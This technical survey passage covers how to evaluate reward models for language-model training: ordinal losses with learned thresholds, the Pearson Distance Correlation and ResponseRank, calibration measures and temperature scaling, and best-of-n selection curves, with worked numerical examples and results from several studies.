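If every training pair already falls in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the ordinal loss, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues proved this and observed the growth in training. They stopped it by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds, so the penalty's weight helps determine the unit of the scores.

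### How close the predictions come

Afsharrad and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the HelpSteer2 strength ratings. One used the ordinal loss, with thresholds symmetric around zero. The other three used the soft-label, margin and scaled losses, which don't produce thresholds, so the researchers froze each trained model and fitted thresholds to its margins on the training pairs. They tested all four versions on 448 held-out pairs.

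Guessing uniformly at random and always answering "about equal" are useful baselines for interpreting the results. If all seven rating levels were equally common, random guesses would be off by 2.29 levels on average. However, Wang and colleagues report that 22% of ratings are 0 and 33% are slight preferences, and the ratings' standard deviation of 1.72 implies that about 28% are at −2 or 2 and 17% at −3 or 3. With that distribution, random guessing gives an MAE of about 2.14, and always answering "about equal" gives about 1.40. Both figures are for the whole dataset, but the second would rarely differ by more than 0.1 in a random sample of 448 pairs.

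| Method | MAE, training pairs | MAE, test pairs | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal loss, thresholds learned jointly | 0.443 | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Soft-label loss, thresholds fitted later | 1.609 | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted later | 0.994 | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted later | 1.320 | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
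| Always "about equal" | about 1.40 | about 1.40 | 22% | 55% | 83% |
| Random level | about 2.14 | about 2.14 | 14% | 40% | 63% |

Joint training gave the best predictions. Its MAE was 38% lower than the soft-label model's, the next-best model, but only 24% lower than the MAE from always answering "about equal". The other three models all did worse than this constant answer on every measure on the test pairs. The margin-loss model's MAE was about what random guessing would give, and the scaled-loss model's was worse.

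These three models' margins may still contain information about strength. For any reward model, thresholds can be set so far apart that every margin falls in the middle interval and every pair is rated "about equal", which gives an MAE of about 1.40 on the training pairs. The best possible thresholds would do at least that well. The soft-label model's MAE was 1.609, so the fitting procedure missed better thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried choosing thresholds to minimise MAE directly and report that this worked less well, which suggests that the search was at fault.

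Fitting the thresholds on the training pairs may also have hurt the results. A reward model's margins are usually wider and more accurate on pairs it has trained on than on new ones, so thresholds that suit the training pairs may not suit the test pairs. The margin-loss model's MAE more than doubled from the training pairs to the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs would be a fairer test of whether joint training is necessary.

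The order of the two responses affects the baseline too. The 1.40 baseline applies if the better response is about equally likely to come first or second, as in the original data. If the preferred response always came first, always answering "slightly better" would give an MAE of about 0.83, lower than the jointly trained model's 1.060. Afsharrad and colleagues' general method uses ratings in both directions, which fits the first case. But when they describe threshold fitting, they subtract the rejected response's score from the preferred one's while still letting ratings run from −3 to 3, so there is some doubt about which case applies.

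The paper also reports higher validation results for a model trained on HelpSteer3, with about 55% exact accuracy, 85% within one level and an MAE of about 0.6. These aren't comparable with the 29.7% and 72.5% for HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 ratings cluster more around −2 and 2, so a model that gets the direction right and always predicts "better" would often match them exactly. Neither set of results includes a figure for how far a single annotator's rating tends to be from the final one, which would show how much room for improvement remains.

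### Ranking accuracy as evidence of learned strength

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared the losses by ranking accuracy, using three base models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. The symmetric ordinal loss had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, for example, it scored 84.3% on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% for the margin loss, but with Zephyr trained on the same data, it scored 76.8%, compared with 80.7% for the soft-label loss. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

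A reward model may rank responses better for reasons other than learning how strong each preference is. In another experiment, the researchers randomly moved every training rating up or down one level, except that ratings could not go past the ends of the scale. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original ratings. Ordinal MAE on unaltered validation pairs also stayed nearly the same. Replacing half the ratings with completely random ones lowered RewardBench accuracy to 75.7%.

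The one-level shifts were equally likely to go in either direction, so they largely cancelled out over thousands of pairs. The paper presents them as a model of annotators who consistently overrate or underrate strength, but errors from annotators who always exaggerate wouldn't cancel. Learned thresholds could adapt to such exaggeration, but the predicted levels would then be exaggerated too.

### How wrong are the wrong margins?

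A reward model's error is more serious when it prefers the worse response by a wider margin. Afsharrad and colleagues measured the severity of errors on RewardBench by averaging the margins of the pairs that each model ranked wrongly. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model made 433 errors, with an average margin of 3.827 in favour of the worse response. The ordinal model made 282 errors, with an average margin of 0.501. They describe the drop in average margin as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors.

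The drop from 433 errors to 282 doesn't depend on the unit of the scores, but the drop in the average wrong margin does. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would also bring its average wrong margin down to 0.50, without changing any ranking. The paper's appendix on error severity compares raw score gaps and describes no step for putting the two models on a common scale. Their scales probably differ, because the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small and the Bradley-Terry loss has no such penalty. The largest wrong margin also fell by about the same factor as the average, from about 20 to 2.5, as would happen if only the unit had changed.

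Dividing each model's average wrong margin by its average margin over all pairs would remove the effect of the unit. If the Bradley-Terry model's margins averaged 7.6 and the ordinal model's averaged 1, both ratios would be 0.5 and neither model's errors would be more severe. The raw size of the margins matters to a developer who swaps reward models without changing the KL penalty, because narrower margins would move the policy less. But raising the penalty's coefficient, β, has the same effect, so a smaller policy change is not evidence that the narrower margins are more accurate.

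### Comparing sizes without a common unit

Kaufmann and colleagues designed the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC) to avoid this problem. For each pair of responses, D is the absolute difference between their true rewards and M is the absolute value of the reward model's margin. PDC is the ordinary correlation between them:

PDC = Cov(D, M) / √(Var(D) × Var(M))

Model B from the earlier example shows how PDC differs from ranking accuracy. The true values of the three responses are 10, 9 and 0, and model B scores them 10, 1 and 0. The true differences between the three pairs are 1, 10 and 9, and model B's margins are 9, 10 and 1. Model B orders every pair correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 100%, but its PDC is −0.32.

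Kaufmann and colleagues prove that PDC has four properties. It does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant (affine invariance). It rises as the sizes of the margins come closer to a straight-line function of the true differences (distance sensitivity). It has a known scale, with 0 for margins whose sizes are unrelated to the true differences and 1 for a perfect linear relationship. It does not depend on which response scores higher (ordinal independence), because taking absolute values removes the sign of each difference.

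The last property means PDC can't be used alone. A model that scored the three responses −10, −9 and 0 would rank every pair wrongly and still have a PDC of 1. Kaufmann and colleagues intend PDC to accompany ranking accuracy, since each measures something the other doesn't. Ordinal MAE, by contrast, combines direction and strength in one number.

They compared PDC with calibration error, which measures how far the probabilities implied by the margins are from the true ones. They generated 1,000 items with known rewards, then introduced errors into perfect predictions. Reversing the direction of some predicted differences left PDC at its maximum, while shuffling their sizes lowered it towards 0. Calibration error got worse in both cases. Doubling all the rewards and adding 5 also changed calibration error but had almost no effect on PDC. They argue that a measure of strength should not depend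 on the unit of reward, because rescaling every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward.

A reward model can have a perfect PDC even if its margins are all off by the same amount. Suppose the true differences for three pairs, each from a different prompt, are 1, 2 and 3, and the margins are 11, 12 and 13. The PDC is 1, but the smallest margin is about 85% of the largest, while the smallest true difference is only a third of the largest. This can't happen among three responses to one prompt, because two of the margins must add up to the third, but most preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt. The two responses in each pair should also share a prompt, since a difference between scores for different prompts depends partly on each prompt's arbitrary zero point.

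The main practical difficulty is that PDC needs true rewards, which real datasets don't have. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on an entire large dataset and treating its scores as the true rewards when evaluating models trained on subsets of the data. They argue that, with enough data, its score differences will be close to the true ones. This shows how much a method can learn from limited data, but it doesn't test the Bradley-Terry assumption. If the model trained on the full dataset gives a spelling error the same margin as dangerous medical advice, a model trained on less data will get a higher PDC by copying this mistake than by correcting it. Payments like those Whitfill and Slocum collected would be a more independent standard.

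### Learning strength from an order of comparisons

Kaufmann and colleagues also developed a training method, ResponseRank, that needs only a signal that ranks some comparisons by strength, such as how quickly people answered, rather than numerical ratings. The method first groups comparisons for which the signal has a consistent meaning, for example by annotator, so that a fast reader's times aren't compared with a slow reader's. It then sorts each group from strongest to weakest and adds an artificial item with a fixed margin of 0 at the end.

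The loss is based on the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. It builds the ranking from the top, and at each step the probability of choosing a comparison is exp(margin) divided by the sum of exp(margin) over everything left, including the artificial item. Suppose a group has two comparisons, and the reward model gives the stronger one a margin of 2 and the weaker one a margin of 1. The probability of the correct order is

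e² / (e² + e¹ + 1) × e¹ / (e¹ + 1) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

Swapping the two margins lowers the probability to 0.22, so training favours giving the stronger preference the wider margin. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same for both orders. For a group with only one comparison, ResponseRank is identical to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix comparisons that have a strength signal with ones that don't.

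Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, with true rewards supplied by a randomly initialised neural network. Each run had 50 training comparisons and 200 test examples. Simulated people answered faster when the difference in reward was larger, but each of five groups had its own speed. In one version, people always chose the better item. In another, their choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. In the third, they followed a drift-diffusion model, a psychological model in which a person accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. About 8% of choices were wrong in the last two versions. The table gives PDC followed by ranking accuracy, averaged over 100 runs.

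| Training method | Choices always correct | Bradley-Terry choices | Drift-diffusion choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseRank | 0.67, 82.1% | 0.68, 80.8% | 0.56, 77.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, choices only | 0.53, 77.7% | 0.53, 76.9% | 0.50, 76.3% |
| ResponseRank without the groups | 0.42, 73.3% | 0.38, 71.0% | 0.33, 69.9% |
| ResponseRank with shuffled times | 0.27, 69.0% | 0.26, 67.3% | 0.23, 67.2% |
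| Predicting strength directly from time | 0.23, 64.2% | 0.24, 64.8% | 0.37, 71.4% |

Choices alone gave a PDC of about 0.5, so a Bradley-Terry model can learn a good deal about strength without any strength labels. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's smoothness, which means it gives similar scores to similar items, so it can combine evidence from many comparisons. Comparing response times within groups improved the results, but ignoring the groups made them worse than using no times at all. Predicting strength directly from time did well only when everyone worked at the same speed. Its PDC was then 0.70 with perfect choices, slightly above ResponseRank's 0.66.

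In all three versions, PDC and ranking accuracy put the five methods in the same order, and methods that learned the true reward function better did better on both measures. PDC can in principle separate strength from direction, as model B shows, but here it would not have changed a developer's choice of method.

Kaufmann and colleagues judged their language-model experiments on MultiPref by ranking accuracy, which doesn't directly show whether the margins improved. The results do suggest that training on a misleading order of preference strength can lower accuracy. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training scored 52.6% on RewardBench 2, while ResponseRank with a random order of strength scored 47.7%. Using recorded response times to set the order did no better, at 47.2%.

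### Distances between whole reward functions

Before PDC, researchers studying reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots had developed ways to compare a learned reward function with a known true one. One of these is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. Like PDC, it uses a Pearson correlation. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that EPIC correlates the rewards themselves after putting them in a standard form, while PDC correlates the absolute sizes of differences. EPIC therefore keeps information about direction.

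EPIC's standard form removes potential shaping, which means adding rewards that cancel out over an episode and so don't affect which policy is best. For a reward model that scores a complete response once, this means that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect. The correlation then doesn't depend on the scores' unit. In the three-response example, model B's scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the true values and a PDC of −0.32. The model that reverses every ranking has a correlation of −1 and a PDC of 1.

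STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a later family of distances that also ignores shaping and the overall unit. In addition, it ignores changes to the reward for individual outcomes that leave every action's expected reward the same. A STARC distance is zero only if both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Model B's distance from the true values would be above zero, because it ranks the always-middle policy below the half-and-half policy and the true values rank it above. EPIC and STARC can't use human strength ratings directly, as ordinal MAE can, because both need a true reward for each response and the ratings only compare one response with another.

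## Do the margins give correct probabilities?

Researchers can measure calibration using only people's choices, whereas PDC, EPIC and STARC need the true rewards. For example, a margin of 1 implies that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Researchers can collect many pairs with margins near 1 and count how often people chose the higher-scoring response. If the share is close to 73%, and predictions at other margins are about as accurate, the reward model is well calibrated.

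### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually sort pairs into bins by predicted probability, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. For each bin, they compute the average prediction and the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-scoring response. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average prediction. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show that the model is overconfident.

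Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |observed share − average prediction|

The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each prediction with what happened, where the outcome is 1 if the person chose the higher-scoring response and 0 if not:

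Brier score = average of (prediction − outcome)²

The table is a worked example with 300 pairs in three bins. It shows what happens when a developer doubles every score.

| Margin | Prediction | People who chose the higher-scoring response | Margin after doubling | Prediction after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62 of 100 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 73 of 100 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 88 of 100 | 4 | 98% |

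The original scores have an ECE of almost zero. Doubling the scores makes the predictions too high by 11, 15 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE rises to 0.12. The Brier score rises from 0.179 to 0.195, while ranking accuracy stays at 74.3%. The Brier score is well above zero even for the original scores because people's choices vary, and a correct prediction of 73% still differs from the outcome of each choice, which is either 0 or 1.

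The order in which a dataset lists the responses can distort the calculation. If the chosen response always comes first and the predictions are for the first response, the observed share is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order. The predictions in the table avoid it because they are always for the higher-scoring response.

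Temperature scaling corrects the unit of the scores. It divides every margin by one number, the temperature T, before computing the probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(margin / T)

Developers choose the T that makes people's choices most probable on pairs the reward model wasn't trained on. In the example, a temperature of 2 undoes the doubling and removes the error. A related method, Platt scaling, also adds an offset inside the logistic function. For comparisons, the offset has to be zero, or the predicted probabilities of preferring A and preferring B wouldn't add up to 100%.

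A single temperature can correct much of the calibration error of a model that is overconfident everywhere. But it scales all margins by the same factor, so it doesn't change ranking accuracy or PDC. If a reward model gives a spelling error the same margin as dangerous medical advice, it will still do so after temperature scaling.

Training can change a reward model's margins with almost no effect on its ranking accuracy. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on soft labels, which give a desired preference probability for each pair. They also trained models on the same labels shuffled among the pairs, so that many pairs had the wrong preference strength. With the Bradley-Terry loss, margins were on average 10% narrower than under ordinary training when the labels were on the right pairs, and 18% narrower when they were shuffled. Accuracy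 changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in both cases. Rescaling with a temperature could equalise the average widths, so this result doesn't establish which model had the better relative margins. But it shows that a developer could attach preference strengths to the wrong pairs without seeing a noticeable loss of accuracy.

### Three different targets

Papers use "calibration" to mean agreement with at least three different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and A contains a factual error while B doesn't.

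| Target | Ideal prediction for A | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | Which response wins the vote |
| Share of annotators | 60% | How many people prefer A |
| Correctness | 0% | Whether A is the right answer |

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the share as each annotator's probability of preferring a response, averaged over the whole population of annotators. A small sample of annotators gives a noisy estimate of this share. With four annotators and a true share of 60%, the standard error is 24 percentage points, so a calibration test has to pool many pairs.

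Calibrating to the majority label can make a model's probabilities match the share of annotators who chose each label less closely. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, using an artificial classification task in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of examples. Temperature scaling on majority labels cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against labels drawn from individual annotators from 6.26% to 9.64%. The majority label for the ambiguous group was always the same, so the fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the predictions more confident.

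Fixing this doesn't require several annotators per example. On four image and text classification benchmarks, Tao and colleagues found that one randomly drawn annotation per example worked as well as the full distribution of votes. The same argument applies to preferences. One person's choice per pair is enough to calibrate margins to the share, if the annotators are drawn at random. Replacing several votes with the majority's choice removes the information that calibration needs.

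Of the three targets, only the share of annotators who prefer a response gives a contested pair a narrower margin than a unanimous one. If the target is the majority label, a wider margin is always better on pairs whose winner the model can predict, even if the vote was close. If the target is correctness, a small slip and a dangerous mistake count the same. The share is therefore the target most relevant to preference strength, but it measures how much annotators agree, which can differ from how strongly they prefer one response.

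*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* makes the gap precise with a model in which each response has an average value and a spread. The probability of preferring A is

Φ((average of A − average of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An average difference of 1 with a combined spread of 1 gives a probability of 84%. So does an average difference of 10 with a combined spread of 10. A Bradley-Terry model has no separate spread, so it can express disagreement only by narrowing the margin, and a perfectly calibrated margin would be the same in both cases.

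The paper separates average from spread by adding two labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The probabilities of exceeding each threshold give two equations for the two unknowns. But in the experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the recovered differences are only as accurate as those models' scores.

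### Recent measurements

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) compared score gaps with human votes. Eight language models acted as judges, rating each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The gap between two responses' average ratings corresponds to a reward model's margin. Each judge scored about 25,000 pairs from LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots.

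Judges and people chose the same response 53% of the time when the gap was small and 85% of the time when it was above 4, excluding ties. The gaps therefore helped predict how many people would agree, but they were on the wrong scale. For the judge Qwen3-32B, treating the raw gap as a Bradley-Terry margin gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14, and fitting one temperature reduced it to 0.03. The fit halved every gap, so a gap of 2 meant a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scored response, instead of 88%. This judge had the lowest ECE of the eight.

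Kargi and Salinas then used the judges' verdicts to estimate Elo ratings for 55 language models. The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. The standard method counts only wins, losses and ties, so a score of 9 against 8 counts as much as 8 against 2. The resulting ratings differed from those based on human votes by 45.9 points on average. Using the calibrated probabilities instead reduced the error to 17.9 points but barely changed the order of the models. A 46-point error makes an even match look like a 57% chance of winning, and an 18-point error makes it look like 53%.

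This is good evidence that the size of a score gap can be useful even when it adds nothing to a ranking. But the evidence is about averages over hundreds of comparisons per model, where errors on single pairs partly cancel out. Kargi and Salinas also report that some Qwen judges did badly on other collections of votes, and recommend rechecking the fit whenever the prompts or models change.

*RewardUQ* trained four types of reward model on Qwen 3 language models of different sizes and measured their calibration on RewardBench. The expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.1. The researchers chose training settings partly for low ECE on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, an AI-labelled dataset, so reward models that aren't tuned this way may do worse. Smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%, and their more confident predictions tended to be slightly overconfident. RewardBench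 has only one label per pair, so these results don't show whether margins are narrower where people disagree.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted each model's scores for the four responses into probabilities that each was the correct one, then pooled these predictions and sorted them into ten bins. Models with lower expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rank higher on the benchmark. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality is more gradual in the first two areas, whereas a small error can make a mathematical answer wrong.

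Part of that correlation could arise even if the margins don't reflect how much better one response is than another. If a model's margins are so wide that it gives one response nearly 100% and the others nearly 0%, its ECE in this test equals half its error rate, so ECE and accuracy would rank such models in the same order. The procedure also doesn't fit a temperature, so it doesn't separate errors in the margins' unit from errors in their relative size. The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry scores must be exponentiated first. Otherwise, the probabilities would depend on the scores' arbitrary zero point and could be negative.

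*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a large improvement, but against a different target. Its reward model assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 and uses the average rating as the reward. Additional training uses labels of "bad", "normal" and "good" to move probability towards ratings of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 respectively. The researchers grouped the ratings into the same three tiers and compared them with labels for RewardBench responses that GPT-4o and people had verified. The ECE was 26.72% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 language model, 10.62% for the ordinal reward model and 5.18% after the additional training.

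These percentages measure how reliably a model places a single response in a quality tier, which is closer to correctness than to the share of people who prefer that response. The additional training also used the type of label that the test measures, and the comparison includes no Bradley-Terry model of the same size. The training improved calibration to quality tiers but lowered ordinary ranking accuracy on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%.

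### How a low ECE can mislead

The choice of bins can hide large errors. Suppose a reward model predicts 60% for pairs on which 80% of people agree, and 80% for an equal number of pairs on which 60% agree. It gives wider margins to the more contested pairs, when it should give them narrower ones. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.20. With one bin covering both groups, the average prediction and the observed share are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but they need more data because a share computed from only a few pairs is unreliable.

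A model can also get a perfect ECE by ignoring differences between pairs. In the first worked example, people chose the higher-scoring response in 74.3% of pairs. A reward model with the same rankings but a margin of 1.06 on every pair would predict 74.3% each time and have an ECE of zero. Park, Greenewald and colleagues warn of this weakness in measures that use bins in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). The Brier score, where lower is better, partly corrects for it. The varied margins score 0.179 and the constant margins score 0.191. But the doubled scores get 0.195, worse than the constant margins, even though the relative sizes of their margins are exactly right. A developer should therefore fit a temperature to each model before using the Brier score to compare what two models have learned about strength of preference.

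Even after that, calibration measures mix errors of direction with errors of size. A model's ECE and Brier score usually get worse when it ranks a pair wrongly with a wide margin, but also when it ranks a pair correctly with too wide a margin. A model with poor rankings can therefore have the same ECE as one with good rankings on the wrong scale. PDC avoids this problem by ignoring direction.

Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that the same score may mean different levels of quality in programming and creative writing, so one temperature fitted to all prompts can be wrong for both. The fit also becomes outdated during reinforcement learning, as the policy starts to produce responses unlike those used to set the temperature.

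Park and colleagues found a similar failure in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as well as the finished answer. They interpreted each score as the chance that a language model would reach the correct answer from that point, then checked it by sampling many continuations. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the ECE was 0.11 on ordinary competition problems and 0.51 on harder ones. Temperature scaling did not transfer to the harder problems. Retraining the final layer, which could take the question and the current step into account, lowered the ECE to 0.09 on the ordinary problems and 0.07 on the harder ones.

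### When correct probabilities matter

Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, and ECE is at best a weak predictor of how good a trained policy will be. A developer who only wants to pick the top response can ignore calibration, but other decisions depend on the probability itself.

A system can use the predicted probability to decide whether to abstain. Suppose it refers a comparison to a person unless its prediction is at least 85%. With the original scores in the first worked example, it decides 100 pairs and gets 88% right, but with the doubled scores it decides 200 pairs and gets 80.5% right. *RewardUQ* adds a range to each prediction because the model may have had little training data. If two rewards are 2 and 1, each uncertain by 0.5 either way, the margin could be from 0 to 2 and the probability from 50% to 88%. A cautious system with a 70% threshold could abstain on this pair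 even though the central estimate is 73%, because the range extends down to 50%.

Correct probabilities also help a system decide how many responses to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a 99% chance of at least one success requires log(0.01) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 7 attempts when p is 50% and 44 when p is 10%. A system that estimates p as 50% when it is actually 10% will stop after 7 attempts, with only a 52% chance of success.

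Park and colleagues tested this rule with a limit of 64 attempts. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters solved 47.6% of the ordinary competition problems when it used all 64 attempts on each. With uncalibrated scores, the rule stopped the model after about one attempt, and it solved 22.8%. With calibrated scores, the model used 64% of the attempts and solved 46.2%. Results on the harder problems were mixed, and some models lost accuracy even though they used nearly all the attempts.

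To weigh a risk, we need to know how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. If a response has a 5% chance of containing dangerous advice, whether to use it depends on how bad that advice would be. A calibrated preference margin doesn't directly give either number. Estimating the probability requires calibration to correctness or safety, and estimating the harm requires a judgement of intensity, such as Whitfill and Slocum's payments.

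Calibration also gives different reward models a common unit. Suppose response A beats response B by 2 on a helpfulness model and loses by 1.5 on a safety model. Adding the raw margins favours A by 0.5. If the helpfulness model needs a temperature of 2 and the safety model is already calibrated, the margins become 1 and −1.5, and the sum favours B by 0.5. Even best-of-n would now choose B. *MO-GRPO* also puts rewards on a common scale, but it normalises them by their spread instead of using people's choices. Neither method determines how much extra helpfulness would justify a given loss of safety, so the developer still has to set the weights.

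## What does picking the best of n responses reveal about a reward model?

A developer who only wants the top response can skip calibration and test the selection directly. In the best-of-n test, the evaluator takes n responses to a prompt, picks the one the reward model scores highest, and measures its true quality. Repeating this over many prompts and for increasing n gives a curve of true quality against n.

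The measure of true quality must come from outside the reward model, such as a person's rating, an answer key or a gold reward, which is a second scorer that the experiment treats as the truth. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. They sampled 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts, which required about 35 million scores. They then divided the gain in gold reward from selecting with the reward model by the gain from selecting with the gold reward. The result is 1 for perfect selection and 0 for random selection. Subtracting it from 1 gives the policy regret as a share of the possible gain.

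Best-of-n changes no weights, but the selected responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's own. If no two responses tie, a response at score percentile u (from 0 to 1) becomes n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected responses gives the usual formula for the KL divergence from the original policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

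The KL divergence formula gives 0.64 at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and 3.17 at n = 64. The formula doesn't include the reward model, so two reward models compared at the same n have moved the policy about equally far. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a proof by Beirami and colleagues that the formula is an upper bound, so the actual divergence can be lower. For example, it is 0 at any n if the policy always gives the same response.

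Raising n has diminishing returns. The selected response's average score percentile is n/(n + 1), which is 80% at n = 4, 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64, while the computation needed to generate the responses grows in proportion to n. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between reward and computation.

### Best-of-K curves

Evaluators can draw one pool of K responses per prompt and reuse it for every n, computing the average result of picking the highest-scoring of n responses from the pool. *Whether or Where?* gives the exact formula, in which the response with the j-th lowest score is picked with probability (j − 1 choose n − 1) / (K choose n).

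Suppose a pool has four responses which, from lowest score to highest, are wrong, right, wrong and right.

| n | Selected response is right | A right response is available | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 17 points |
| 3 | 75% | 100% | 25 points |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built curves like this into a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The number of responses to choose from, K, runs from 1 to 32. The responses are four language models' answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and a program can mark each answer right or wrong. They also checked the benchmark against policies trained with nine of the reward models.

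PPE reduces each curve to three numbers: the maximum score, which is the highest point on the curve; the end score, which is its value at K = 32; and the squared error between the selected response and the best one available, averaged over all values of K. With right-or-wrong marking, the squared error is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong answer even though a right one is available, and 0 otherwise, so its average is the average gap between the two curves. In the example, the maximum and end scores are both 100% and the squared error is 0.10.

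On responses from Gemma 2 9B, the reward model Athene-RM-70B had a maximum of 70.2%, an end score of 68.1% and a squared error of 0.093. A crude baseline that favours long answers got 50.8%, 46.3% and 0.241 on the same measures. An end score below the maximum can be a sign of reward gaming, but a noisy curve usually peaks a little above its last point even without gaming. Frick and colleagues mostly dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, so the percentages don't measure how much selection would help on ordinary questions.

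A reward model's result depends heavily on which language model wrote the responses. By squared error, InternLM2-7B-Reward came second of 14 scorers on responses from Llama 3 8B and eleventh on responses from Claude 3 Haiku, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B came eleventh on Llama 3 8B and second on Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts also differed between the language models, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, developers would do well to run the test on responses from the policy they intend to use.

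The result can also only be interpreted alongside a lower and an upper reference score. In *Skill-RM* (2026), a new reward system selected from ten responses to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and reached 97.8% accuracy. The baseline method already reached 97.7%, and perfect selection from the same responses would reach 97.9%, so a better reward model could improve on the baseline by at most 0.2 percentage points.

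### Only the order matters

Any change that keeps the order of a prompt's scores leaves the best-of-n choice the same. *Whether or Where?* expresses the average true quality of the selected response as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

where Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at score percentile u. The scores enter only through the percentiles.

Models A and B from the first example therefore get identical results at every n, even though model B's margins are badly wrong. A good result is evidence that the reward model orders the top responses well, but not that its margins are the right size.

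Best-of-n takes preference strength into account, but only through the true values. Suppose a reward model swaps the top two of three responses to a prompt. If the true values are 10, 9 and 0, the mistake loses 1 point of value, and if they are 10, 1 and 0, it loses 9. Ranking accuracy would record one wrong pair out of three in both cases. Best-of-n therefore penalises a reward model more for mistakes that matter more, but it doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish large differences in value from small ones.

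The scoring method determines how much of this weighting remains. PPE's right-or-wrong marking removes it, since a slip in the last line and complete nonsense both score 0. Wen and colleagues also use a best-of-5 score that divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible on that prompt. If three responses have true values of 10, 9 and 0, choosing the middle one scores 0.73. It also scores 0.73 if the values are 5.10, 5.09 and 5.00, although the chosen response is then only 0.01 worse than the best, instead of 1. Their main figure averages over prompts before dividing, so prompts with more at stake keep their greater weight.

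### What ranking accuracy would predict

If a reward model's errors were pure random noise, the best-of-n test would add little, because ranking accuracy would already determine the result. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and let ρ be the correlation between reward and true quality.

For two responses from the same policy, the true difference and the margin are also normal with correlation ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both have the same sign. After rescaling, the combinations of true difference and noise spread evenly in every direction around zero. The true difference changes sign across one line through zero and the margin across another, and the angle between the two lines is arccos(ρ). The signs disagree in a share arccos(ρ)/π of all directions, so

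ranking accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

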